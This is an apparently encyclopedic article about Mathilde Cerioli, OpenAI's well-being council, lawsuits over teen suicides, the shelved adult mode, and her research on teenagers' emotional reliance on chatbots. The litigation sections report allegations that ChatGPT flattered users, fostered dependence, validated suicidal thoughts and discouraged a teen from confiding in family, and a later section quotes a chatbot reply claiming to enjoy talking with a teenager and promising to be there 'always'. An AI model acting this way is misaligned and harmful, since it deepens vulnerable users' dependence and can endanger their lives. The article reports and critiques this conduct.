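# Mathilde Cerioli and OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

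## Why OpenAI formed the council and why it chose Cerioli

Mathilde Cerioli is a cognitive neuroscientist who studies how artificial intelligence affects children's thinking and emotions. She co-founded everyone.AI, a nonprofit that studies the benefits and risks of AI for children, and is its chief scientist. On 14 October 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, named her to its new Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a panel of eight outside researchers and clinicians. The council advises OpenAI on what healthy interactions with AI look like, but the company makes the decisions. The council later opposed OpenAI's plan for an "adult mode" that would let verified adults have erotic text conversations with ChatGPT.

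OpenAI and the press explain the council's origin differently. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the announcement of 14 October, presents the panel as the formal version of consultations the company had started earlier that year. The headline of Ammon News' *OpenAI forms expert council to bolster safety measures after FTC inquiry* links the council to a government investigation. Both accounts can be partly right, as the order of events in 2025 helps to show.

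### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. It was the first suit of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Another chatbot company, Character.AI, had faced a similar suit since the previous autumn. The judge in that case had let most of the family's claims proceed and had rejected the argument that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, so OpenAI had reason to take the Raines' suit seriously.

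The Raines' complaint concerns the product's design as much as particular answers. According to Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that represents them, they allege that GPT-4o, the model their son used, fostered psychological dependence, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family, and finally gave instructions and encouragement that contributed to his death. Their legal claims are wrongful death, design defect, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive business practices. Fortune (2025) reported a further allegation that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement and session length ahead of safety.

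OpenAI at first offered its sympathies and said it was reviewing the filing. On 25 November 2025, six weeks after announcing the council, it set out a defence in a court filing of its own. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death "a tragedy" and denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that Raine had told it of recurring suicidal thoughts dating back to several years before he first used it.

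These accounts conflict less on the facts than they appear to, because a chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and still deepen a user's dependence on it over the same months. The parties mainly disagree about what caused the death.

### The September post and the pressure from Washington

On 2 September, one week after the Raines sued, OpenAI included the council in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), a preview of its safety work for the following 120 days. The company wrote that it had begun convening experts in youth development, mental health and human-computer interaction "earlier this year", but it did not name them. They would help OpenAI define and measure well-being, set priorities and design later safeguards.

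In the same post, OpenAI distinguished the council from the Global Physician Network, a much larger group that had more than 250 physicians at the time. Some of them test and advise on how ChatGPT responds to users in distress, and over 90 had contributed to research on how OpenAI's models should behave in mental health conversations. OpenAI also promised parental controls within a month. These let a parent link to a teenager's ChatGPT account, limit its use and receive some safety alerts.

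In its 2 September post, OpenAI implied that the council predated the lawsuit, but it had an obvious interest in saying so at the time. "Earlier this year" could mean February or mid-August. In its October announcement, OpenAI described the early stage more modestly, saying it had consulted "many of these experts informally" and then broadened its search as it "formalized the new council". By that account, what it had called a council on 2 September was still a looser set of consultations. Most plausibly, OpenAI was already taking advice from some of these people before the Raines sued, and the suit gave it a strong reason to turn the arrangement into a public body with named members. No document from inside the company has confirmed or refuted this.

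The pressure grew later in September. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into how chatbots from several technology companies, including OpenAI, could harm children and teenagers. The Raine family testified on the same subject before the Senate Judiciary Committee that month. Neither the inquiry nor the hearing amounted to a finding against OpenAI, but together they broadened the concern from one family's loss to how companies generally build chatbots for minors.

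OpenAI had described its plans for a council before the FTC inquiry began, so the inquiry cannot have been the council's origin. But it was part of the context in which the company chose and presented the members. Ammon News reported that by the October announcement, OpenAI had released the parental controls and was building an age-prediction model that estimates from account and usage signals whether a user is under 18. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which brought together its protections for minors as a set of features and restrictions for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds.

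### The litigation since the council began

OpenAI faced many more lawsuits during the council's first year. On 6 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven suits in California on behalf of six adults and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey. Four of the seven had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that the model was psychologically manipulative and dangerously sycophantic, meaning prone to flatter users and agree with them (Fortune, 2025).

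On 3 February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated these suits with the Raines' and four others, so that one judge could manage all twelve cases, which families had filed in different counties. It also paused the cases until that judge took over. OpenAI supported the coordination. Matthew Raine opposed it, understandably, since his case was the oldest and now had to wait for the rest.

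In their petition for coordination, the plaintiffs' lawyers blame specific design choices: a memory that stores intimate personal details, human-like mannerisms that convey empathy, heightened sycophancy, and round-the-clock availability that can displace other people. Researchers call features that make a chatbot seem human "anthropomorphic cues". The harm the lawyers allege is a severe form of emotional reliance, the field's term for a user's dependence on a chatbot for comfort or company. Both terms are also common in discussions of AI and children outside the courts.

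The proceeding has kept growing. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, counted about two dozen suits at a hearing on 24 July, where plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. By 1 December, 33 suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

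The families' lawsuits depend largely on whether ChatGPT counts as a product or a service. Makers of a defective product can be liable for harm even if they took reasonable care, but a claim over a service generally requires proof of negligence. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. The families say it is a product, and that choices such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety are defects in it. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, also published on 1 December 2026, describes the dispute as still open, and no one has reported a trial date for the Raines.

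State governments have also taken legal action. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, in the circuit court for Highlands County. The state claims product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). It asks for civil penalties and an order stopping the company from collecting certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. The first numbered paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) consists of the words "Not so", and the first footnote cites OpenAI's web page on parental controls.

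Eight more states followed on 14 October 2026, exactly a year after OpenAI presented its council: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, write that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The attorneys general also accuse OpenAI of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to build dependency, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. If the states are right that OpenAI's public safety measures create a false impression of safety, a council of respected experts could add to that impression unless its advice changes the product.

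### Cerioli's work before the council

According to a Seton Hall Law speaker biography that appears to date from early 2025, Cerioli specializes in child development and has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience (the study of how the brain produces abilities such as attention, memory and reasoning) and a master's in psychology. Her research concerns AI and children's cognitive and socio-emotional development, meaning how they learn to think, manage their feelings and get on with other people.

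She had also worked with AI companies before OpenAI appointed her. Through everyone.AI and in partnership with the Paris Peace Forum, Cerioli helped launch iRAISE, a coalition of governments, companies, researchers and NGOs on AI and children. Its stated aim, under the longer name used in the biography, the Beneficial AI for Children Coalition, is to steer the development and adoption of AI towards what benefits children and adolescents. Eleven governments were working with the coalition at that point, along with UNICEF, UNESCO, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and the American family-advice organisation Common Sense Media.

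OpenAI thus had a connection to Cerioli's organisation months before the Raines sued. It may well have learned of her work through the coalition, although it has not said how it found her. She had already chosen to work on the problem alongside the companies, so she was not a stranger recruited from among OpenAI's critics.

Most of Cerioli's colleagues on the council study related subjects. David Bickham researches young people's social media use and its effects on their mental health. Munmun De Choudhury applies computational methods to online technology and mental health, David Mohr studies how technology can help prevent and treat depression and anxiety, and Tracy Dennis-Tiwary makes digital games for mental health. Robert Ross, a former paediatrician, led a health foundation. Cerioli is not the only member who knows about young people, but she is the only one of these six whom OpenAI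 describes as researching AI itself.

The difference in field matters because clinicians and developmental scientists tend to start from different questions. Someone who treats depression will want to know whether a chatbot recognises distress in a user and responds well. A developmental scientist also asks how years of ordinary use affect a child who is not ill, and whether a design that suits adults suits someone still learning how friendship and disagreement work. Research on social media covers only part of this, because those platforms mostly connect young people with other people, while a chatbot takes the other person's place in the conversation.

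Two of the lawsuits illustrate why OpenAI might want both kinds of knowledge. In the Raine case, OpenAI cites in its defence a history of suicidal thoughts, which clinicians know how to look for. In October 2026 the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued over his death and said he had no such history. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) allege that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT changed his outlook over a few months, and that developing minds are not equipped for such exchanges. No court has tested that claim. If it is even partly right, a safeguard triggered by signs of acute distress would act late for a child like him, and OpenAI would need advice on what kinds of conversation suit which ages.

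### How OpenAI presented the choice

OpenAI introduces Cerioli in two sentences of its announcement. It identifies her as chief scientific officer of everyone.AI, which it describes as "a nonprofit helping people understand the opportunities and risks of AI for children", lists her degrees, and says that her research "focuses on how AI intersects with child cognitive and emotional development". OpenAI does not explain why it chose any individual member. It comes closest when it says that teenagers use ChatGPT differently from adults, so it included several people who understand how to build technology that supports healthy youth development, a description that fits Cerioli.

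It is less clear whether Cerioli advised OpenAI before October 2025. The company says it informally consulted "many" of the future members while developing the parental controls, but it does not name them. Individual members helped it decide which controls to build first, how to notify parents when a teenager seemed to be in distress, and what tone those messages should take. OpenAI says it later sought more experts in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. Cerioli, who has a master's degree in psychology, could belong to either group. Her coalition's work with OpenAI does not settle the matter, because a company can take part in a coalition on children and AI without consulting the coalition's founders about parental controls.

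## What the council can do, and the criticism of its make-up

The council advises OpenAI and cannot overrule it. "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," OpenAI wrote when it introduced the members. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the council would advise on its product, research and policy decisions, and in October that members would also "pose questions". At first, the council's remit covered both ChatGPT and OpenAI's video generator, Sora.

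### How the council works

OpenAI said it would hold regular check-ins with the members on its general approach and recurring meetings on particular subjects, such as how AI should behave in sensitive situations and which guardrails would help users most. It did not say how often either would happen. The first session took place in person the week before the announcement. Staff presented the company's current work, and the members met the teams they would be advising. According to ICT&Health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT*, the discussion focused mainly on AI's potential benefits, such as strengthening social ties and emotional support for people who have little help offline. This focus was optimistic given that OpenAI was facing a wrongful death suit, though a first meeting may simply have stayed general.

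In the only example of advice in OpenAI's announcement, individual members advised on which parental controls to build first and how to alert parents. OpenAI wanted the alerts to feel "caring and respectful" to the teenager as well as the family. Tone matters because a parent who receives an alarming message may confront the child, and a teenager who feels spied on may move to another chatbot. But the advice concerned the order and wording of features that OpenAI was building anyway. It also came from individuals before the council formally existed, so it is weak evidence of how the eight members work as a group.

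A second example is a feature for adults. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, OpenAI said that it was working closely with experts from the council and the Global Physician Network on a way for users to designate someone who could receive a warning about them. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the feature's rollout, which began in May. The user names another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that seems to indicate serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case. If they also think the danger seems serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason but no transcript. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under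 an hour.

Council member Munmun De Choudhury called Trusted Contact "a step forward to human empowerment" in OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI says that the council and the physicians informed the work, but it does not say who proposed the feature, what the members wanted to change, or whether any of them had doubts.

The council's independence is hard to judge for the same reason. OpenAI's October 2025 announcement contains no terms of reference or rules on conflicts of interest. OpenAI also does not say there whether it pays the members, how long they serve, or whether they may speak publicly about what it shows them. It promised to keep "sharing what comes out of this work", but did not commit to publishing minutes or the members' recommendations. Companies often pay outside advisers, and a fee would not make the advice worthless, but it would help the public to know about any payment, particularly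 when a member praises a product in the company's own announcement.

### The founding members and the later list

The council began with eight people. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* summarised their fields as psychology, psychiatry, human-computer interaction, developmental science and clinical practice. The table groups them roughly by expertise, starting with those who know most about children.

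| Member | Position in October 2025 | Expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Mathilde Cerioli | everyone.AI | AI and children's cognitive and emotional development |
| David Bickham | Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard Medical School | Social media and young people's mental health |
| Robert Ross | Former head of The California Endowment, a health foundation | Paediatrics and public health |
| Sara Johansen | Stanford University | Psychiatry and digital mental health |
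| David Mohr | Northwestern University | Technology to prevent and treat depression and anxiety |
| Tracy Dennis-Tiwary | Hunter College and Arcade Therapeutics | Digital games for mental health |
| Munmun De Choudhury | Georgia Tech | Computational study of online technology and mental health |
| Andrew Przybylski | University of Oxford | Effects of video games and social media on well-being |

By June 2026 OpenAI listed only six members on its page about the council. Johansen and Przybylski were missing, and OpenAI gave no reason on the page for either absence. It also no longer stated the council's size. The page was still dated 14 October 2025 and still described the members as "this initial group", so a new reader would reasonably assume that the six were the founding members.

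Johansen has since spoken publicly for OpenAI, as its head of mental health and well-being product policy, in *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026), published on 6 August. OpenAI does not say in that post when she took the job, or connect it with the change in the list.

### The missing suicide prevention expert

The best-known criticism of the council's make-up is that none of its eight members was a suicide prevention expert, although OpenAI had set up the panel in the weeks after a family sued the company over their son's suicide. The technology site Ars Technica made this criticism in October 2025, and ICT&Health repeated it.

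The omission matters because suicide prevention is a specialism that covers questions such as how to ask someone about suicidal thoughts, how to keep them away from lethal means, and what to do in the first hours of a crisis. A psychiatrist or depression researcher will know some of this, but someone who studies social media or designs therapeutic games may know much less. The members had already advised OpenAI on what to tell parents when a teenager seems to be in distress, and that message could reach a family during a crisis.

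OpenAI could reply that it gets this expertise elsewhere. In the same announcement, it said that the Global Physician Network's work on ChatGPT spans psychiatry, psychology, paediatrics and crisis intervention. In a later post about context in sensitive conversations, it mentioned psychiatrists and psychologists in the network with expertise in suicide prevention and self-harm. They advised on "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise signs of harmful intent that build up across several conversations. They helped decide when to create a summary, how much of the earlier conversation might matter, and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

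This is detailed work on a problem close to the one in the Raine case, where the conversations went on for months. Two weeks after announcing the council, OpenAI also reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut the responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI defined the desired behaviour itself, but the work shows that clinical advice was reaching the people who train the model.

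The network shows that OpenAI did not neglect suicide specialists altogether, but the complaint about the council still partly stands, because OpenAI gave the two groups different work. The physicians mostly help decide how ChatGPT should respond once a conversation has turned dangerous, while the council advises on broader matters, such as OpenAI's priorities and future safeguards. A suicide specialist might have useful advice on these too, for instance on whether a feature that encourages intimacy with a chatbot should exist at all. OpenAI has not explained why it could not include one among the council's eight members.

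The network is also harder for outsiders to assess. OpenAI published the council members' names and credentials, but its announcements of September and October 2025 described the physicians only by number, country and specialty. In May 2026 OpenAI wrote of more than 260 licensed physicians in the network, and in August it said that it worked with "more than 260 mental health experts". If these are the same people, the second description is too generous, because the network has included general practitioners and paediatricians from the start.

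On some projects the gap in the council's expertise may have made little practical difference. For Trusted Contact, OpenAI consulted organisations that specialise in suicide prevention and worked closely with the American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for psychologists in the United States. In August 2026 it announced plans to extend its work with the APA. The two organisations will write guidance for parents, help clinicians and school psychologists recognise overreliance on AI, and bring teenagers and families together to describe how they use it. All this falls within the council's subject, yet OpenAI did not mention the council in the announcement. One omission proves little, especially as OpenAI had credited the council with work on Trusted Contact three months earlier, but it does show that the company now has several sources of advice on young people and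 need not rely on the council.

An opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025) raised a more basic objection. Without naming the council, it accused OpenAI of preferring "meaningless public relations gestures toward safety" to making a safe product. It argued that a safe chatbot would flatter users less and hold their attention for less time, making it less attractive and much less profitable. The article drew on the advice of Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist with decades of work in suicide prevention, the kind of specialist the council lacks. If this argument is right, adding a specialist like her to the council would help only if OpenAI were willing to take advice that cost it money. The council's members gave OpenAI such advice a few months after the council began.

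### The adult mode dispute

On 14 October 2025, hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced adult mode on X, with a launch planned for December. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Altman had not warned employees. The post annoyed some of them, partly because it came so soon after the council's introduction. Altman suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue.

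The investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, were among those who quickly criticized the plan. Altman answered that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", as Fortune (2025) reported. He compared the plan to the R rating for films, which leaves adults free to choose while protecting younger viewers. He said OpenAI would still forbid content that harms others and would respond appropriately to users in a mental health crisis.

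His argument rests on adults' freedom and is reasonable up to a point. Adults can buy erotic novels without consulting psychologists. But unlike a novel, a chatbot answers its user, remembers past conversations and adapts to what the user seems to want. The council objected more to this difference than to the sexual content itself.

OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and according to the Journal the members opposed it unanimously. They argued that AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence on the chatbot, and that minors would find ways around the age checks. One member pointed to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder does not name this member or link the phrase to Cerioli. The council raised the danger of suicide even without a suicide specialist,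 which weakens the criticism of its make-up a little, although a specialist could have said more precisely which users were at risk and why.

The company had already told the members that it meant to go ahead despite their concerns. The Decoder's introduction describes their opposition as a vote, while the body of the article reports only unanimous pushback. Either way, OpenAI was free to disregard it. The episode also differs from the earlier examples of the council's work, because OpenAI had wanted to know how to build the parental controls well, whereas in January the members told it not to build something that its chief executive had already promised in public.

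OpenAI employees also warned of compulsive use, of users moving towards more extreme material, and of erotic chats replacing real relationships. TechRadar, citing the Journal, reported that Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, lost her job early in 2026, soon after raising concerns about adult mode. OpenAI says her departure was unrelated to those concerns and followed an allegation of discrimination, which Beiermeister calls "absolutely false". The public evidence does not settle which account is right.

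OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers found it harder than expected to reverse that training reliably. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that when the engineers used data with sexual content, the models also produced illegal scenarios, including incest and bestiality, that were difficult to filter out. The company planned to offer only text at first, with no erotic images, voice or video, but this did not solve the problem. Its age prediction also still mistook some minors for adults.

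OpenAI missed its December date and then a second one in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to concentrate on other products. It also acknowledged internal concerns and technical difficulties, but said adult mode was still coming. Later that month the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely. OpenAI told the newspaper that it would do long-term research on how erotic conversations and emotional attachment to a chatbot affect people before deciding.

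It is unclear how much the council contributed to this decision. The Next Web lists the advisers' warnings among the causes, along with technical problems, employees' unease and investors' doubts. It suggests that the investors may have been decisive, since some of them asked why OpenAI should risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) and a short Reuters report by Akash Sriram, which summarise the same Financial Times report, attribute the resistance to staff and investors and do not mention the council. Both also connect the decision with OpenAI's wish to drop side projects. OpenAI announced in the same week that it would close Sora.

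The order of events also suggests that the council did not stop adult mode by itself. After the members objected in January, OpenAI kept the plan for about two months, and in early March it was still promising to release the feature. It gave way only after technical failures, investors' doubts and a change of business strategy. Still, the research that OpenAI now says it needs concerns emotional attachment, which was the council's main worry and has little to do with investors' fears for the company's reputation. OpenAI's employees had raised similar concerns, so the council cannot take sole credit for that focus. Its advice was most likely one of several reasons OpenAI gave way.

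OpenAI has postponed adult mode but has not abandoned it. The Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported on 6 September 2026 that the project still had no launch date and that ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic requests (*ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026).

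## What Cerioli has said about the council and about AI for children

Cerioli appears to have said nothing publicly about the council, in English or French, since joining it. Public information about the council's purpose and early work comes from OpenAI and the press, and it would be wrong to treat their descriptions as hers. The same applies to the opposition to adult mode, which the press attributed to the members as a group.

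In Pixel Parenting's *Why Kids Bond With an AI Companion, and How to Approach It* (2026), a podcast of 16 June, Cerioli discussed chatbots and children for most of 45 minutes without mentioning the council. The host introduced her by her scientific training, her early career as a child neuropsychologist and her post at everyone.AI. The biography in OECD's *Mathilde Cerioli*, a speaker page, also leaves out the council. More surprisingly, so does the one in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), the recording and transcript of a panel on young people's well-being that the company posted on 26 June. That biography lists her degrees, her posts at everyone.AI and iRAISE, and her publications.

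The most likely explanation is that speakers reuse a standard biography. Still, Cerioli shared that panel with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and viewers could not have learned from her biography that she also advised the company. A complete ban on members speaking about their work seems unlikely, since De Choudhury praised Trusted Contact in an OpenAI announcement.

Cerioli's views on children and chatbots are much better documented. She set them out on the June panel, on the podcast and in her research, which she publishes under the name Neugnot-Cerioli.

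### From homework to companionship

The June panel took place in Paris shortly before the G7 summit in Evian. Lisa Robinson, an OECD policy analyst, moderated it, and the other speaker was Clara Chappaz, France's ambassador for digital affairs and AI. The speaker labels in the transcript are mixed up, but the context shows which remarks are Cerioli's.

She began with how quickly young people's habits had changed. Two years earlier, parents and teachers had mainly worried about cheating on homework, and researchers had designed their surveys around that. Now, she said, at least one in two teenagers occasionally used AI for companionship or more personal questions, a use the surveys had not asked about at first.

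On the podcast, she cited research by Common Sense Media and said that half of young users turned to AI for emotional support. She had been more cautious in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026), a report published in March. There she wrote that about half of American teenagers regularly used AI companions and that "a sizable subset" did so for social interaction and emotional support. She also cited a British survey by Internet Matters, in which 35 per cent of children aged 9 to 17 said that talking to a chatbot felt like talking to a friend. The figure was 50 per cent among children with special educational needs or certain health conditions.

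Lehane told the same panel that about 90 per cent of ChatGPT users aged 13 to 18 used it for learning in a given week. This is compatible with Cerioli's account, because she thinks using it for schoolwork leads teenagers to ask it for personal advice. She said on the podcast that a teenager gets good help with homework, then asks about a quarrel with a friend and finds that answer useful too.

Cerioli told the panel that this shift had been foreseeable. About two and a half years earlier, experts had repeatedly told her that emotional reliance would be the next big problem for teenagers' mental health. They had little direct evidence about AI and children, but they knew how adolescents develop, how people form attachments, and how "parasocial" relationships work. A parasocial relationship feels social even though the other side cannot reciprocate, such as a fan's bond with a celebrity.

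The timing is plausible, since *The Future of Child Development in the AI Era* (Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty, 2024) had drawn on experts in AI and child development by May 2024. But Cerioli was recalling these warnings after they had proved correct, and people tend to remember accurate predictions better than mistaken ones. She wants companies to consult researchers early, while a product is still easy to change, and to involve young people, who know about uses that adults do not think to ask about. This practical conclusion does not depend on the experts having been right about everything. She admitted in March that her own coalition had not yet given young people a fixed role in its methods and decisions.

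### Why she worries about agreeable chatbots

Cerioli's main argument about companionship is that teenagers learn from friction with each other. Adolescents are often blunt, and a friend who says "I hate when you do that" teaches a teenager to stop doing it. She told the podcast that such friction is a useful part of development. In the March report, she explains that an unexpected reaction prompts teenagers to revise their assumptions and adjust their behaviour. A chatbot that is always available and usually agrees offers fewer such corrections, at an age when social contact is especially rewarding to the brain.

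Cerioli says a teenager may benefit from asking a chatbot for three ways to handle a quarrel, trying one and learning from the result. She is more concerned about teenagers who run every text message through a chatbot before sending it, or who no longer ask parents and friends for advice. Asking a parent strengthens the relationship, even if the chatbot would give a better answer.

She also warns against shaming teenagers. After one of her talks, a young user told her they had once spent 20 hours of a weekend with an AI companion. The user had stopped completely and then grieved for the relationship, but was too ashamed to tell anyone. Cerioli therefore advises parents to ask what a child gets from the chatbot before judging the habit.

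Cerioli attributes part of the problem to how companies train chatbots. The models learn from human writing, much of it about relationships. Developers then ask people to compare answers and train the model towards the ones they prefer, which tend to be warm and sociable. On Pixel Parenting, she said this did not imply that developers had bad intentions. She was more critical in March, when she wrote that emotional reliance "has commercial value" and that a company that rewards retention gives itself an incentive to build relationship-like products. Both explanations can be true, because training may produce a sociable chatbot without anyone planning it, and a company that profits from frequent use then has less reason to correct it. The families suing OpenAI go further, alleging that it knowingly favoured emotional intimacy over safety. Cerioli has not endorsed that claim in either place.

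Neugnot-Cerioli acknowledges that the evidence for long-term harm is still thin. She cites a study by Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) in which adolescents rated chatbots as more human-like when they were more relational, and those with weaker relationships and more stress were especially drawn to these chatbots. This supports her concern about who is most at risk, but it does not show what happens to them later. She also cites Fang and colleagues (2025), who found that adults who spent more time with a chatbot each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this link does not show which causes the other.

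The evidence that design matters is firmer in education. In a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2024), which she also cites, high school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. Those with a standard chatbot did better during practice but worse once they lost access to it. A version that gave hints and had other guardrails largely avoided this problem. Because the experiment tested mathematics, not friendship, it supports only her broader point that a tool should help young people practise a skill without doing the work for them.

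### Four age bands, and behaviour as well as content

Robinson asked the panel what would make an AI tool appropriate for children. Cerioli replied that most discussions treat everyone under 18 as one group, or at best separate out children under 13. She recommends at least four age bands: under 3, under 6, under 13 and under 18. She said that parents already make such distinctions with films, and that she would watch *Jurassic Park* with her 13-year-old but not with a three-year-old.

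Her reasons go beyond frightening content. She explained on the podcast that children between about four and eight are learning to work out what other people think and feel. A talking toy gives them poor practice because it has no mind to understand, and a child can dismiss it in ways that a friend would not accept. Teenagers have largely moved on to other tasks, such as finding a place among their peers, so the same conversational design can interfere with different skills at different ages.

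The age bands come from a report that Cerioli led and wrote with Daniel Hipp of the research organisation Children and Screens. Children and Screens' *Mapping of GenAI Impacts on Child Development* describes the report as an iRAISE response to a G7 call for scientific work on generative AI and minors. According to TLC Lab, a research group whose members helped edit the report, the bands are meant to guide policies that change with a child's development. Children and Screens' *Shaping GenAI's Impact on Child Development* (2026) announced the report's launch at a webinar on 21 May with young people, researchers, policymakers and AI industry staff.

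Cerioli told the June panel that 50 experts had endorsed the report. The support is substantial, though some of it came from within her circle. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, one of the endorsers, had spoken at an iRAISE workshop, and Irakli Beridze of the United Nations had joined a panel that Cerioli moderated in October 2025.

The bands would change ChatGPT less than they might seem to, because OpenAI's teen protections cover ages 13 to 17, which is almost exactly Cerioli's oldest band. The younger bands matter more for toys, school software and children who get around age limits. Her scheme also groups 13-year-olds with 17-year-olds, but she asks for "at least" four bands, so that group could be divided. Any such system depends on knowing a user's age, as Chappaz pointed out on the panel.

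Cerioli also demands that companies judge how a chatbot behaves as well as what it tells a child. In the March report, she illustrates this with a teenager who has fought with a jealous best friend. Workshop participants wrote two replies with nearly the same practical advice: talk when you are both calm, explain how the jealousy feels, and set a boundary if it continues. The plainer reply suggested talking to a trusted adult if the teenager felt stuck. In the warmer one, the chatbot claimed to have been through the same thing "at your age", promised to be there, and asked the teenager to report back so they could plan the next message together.

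Both replies would pass a filter for harmful content, but the warmer one claims a childhood the chatbot never had and makes the chatbot a continuing partner in the friendship. On the podcast, Cerioli compared this to the difference between a friend and a banker. People call a friend after a bad day because they have learned from past conversations that a friend welcomes such calls, and a chatbot's manner can teach a child to expect the same of it.

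### The iRAISE assessment tool

iRAISE is turning this idea into a tool for rating chatbots. On the June panel, Cerioli said that it covered 15 behaviours at three levels, which iRAISE had identified in consultation with more than 20 experts:

| Level | What raters look at | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphic | Whether the chatbot seems human | Claiming emotions or intentions |
| Interactional | How it talks | Imitating the user's speech, using its own name, making jokes |
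| Relational | How it frames the relationship | Presenting itself as a friend |

The work began with companies' questions, such as how human a chatbot should seem and how often it should remind users that it is not a person. Cerioli's team then consulted researchers and drafted a list of behaviours. In autumn 2025 it tested a version with 12 behaviours at the iRAISE Lab, a two-day workshop for industry staff, academics and child-safety groups. Participants wrote replies to realistic messages from teenagers and compared versions with stronger and weaker social cues. Some categories proved too broad to reliably separate a supportive tone from agreement, flattery or real help with reasoning, so the team revised the draft.

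Cerioli rejects a yes-or-no test because the right amount of a behaviour depends on the situation. Some empathy is appropriate. A tutor should take the initiative and ask which part of a lesson a child did not understand, but the same persistence may be unwise when a child is in distress. The tool therefore places each behaviour on a scale. iRAISE systematically questions experts to set the thresholds at which a behaviour moves from appropriate to high risk, and Cerioli reported strong consensus among the experts.

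Cerioli accepts some firm limits. She lists seven for users under 18, on which the workshop's participants largely agreed. Among other things, chatbots should not engage in romantic or sexual roleplay, encourage exclusivity, obscure that they are not human, or discourage a teenager from leaving a conversation. They should also direct a teenager who mentions self-harm to human help. The participants did not settle how much empathy a chatbot should express, or whether phrases such as "I want to help" imply too much. The limit on sexual content concerns minors, so it does not show what she thinks of erotic chat for verified adults.

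Her clearest example on the panel was an exchange in which a teenager tells a chatbot that it is like a best friend. The chatbot answers that it is an AI and cannot experience friendship "quite the same way humans do", but adds that it truly enjoys their conversations and that the teenager can count on it "always".

This answer would pass a yes-or-no test of whether the chatbot discloses that it is an AI, but it looks much worse on the three-level scale. "Enjoy" claims a feeling, which is an anthropomorphic cue, and the promise to always be there is a relational cue. Even the disclaimer is weak, since "quite the same way" suggests that the chatbot experiences some other kind of friendship. Cerioli concluded that such disclaimers achieve little if the chatbot goes on to act like a friend.

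She could not remember which model had produced the answer and said that they all did much the same, so the example illustrates her method but is not evidence about ChatGPT in particular. It is still relevant to OpenAI's policy, because Lehane went on to list regular reminders that the user is talking to an AI among the company's five basic protections for teenagers. By Cerioli's reasoning, a reminder helps only if the rest of the conversation is consistent with it.

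The tool has two important weaknesses. Agreement among experts shows what they consider risky, but only studies of young people over time can show which behaviours harm them and at what intensity. Cerioli wrote in March that the workshop could not prove long-term effects, and that its invented replies might not match those of real products. The second weakness is that companies' involvement in the work, while making them more likely to use the results, lets them influence the questions others will use to judge them. For instance, one of the companies' original questions was whether to limit the length of conversations, which Cerioli acknowledges her approach cannot fully answer.

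### Her optimism and the October panel

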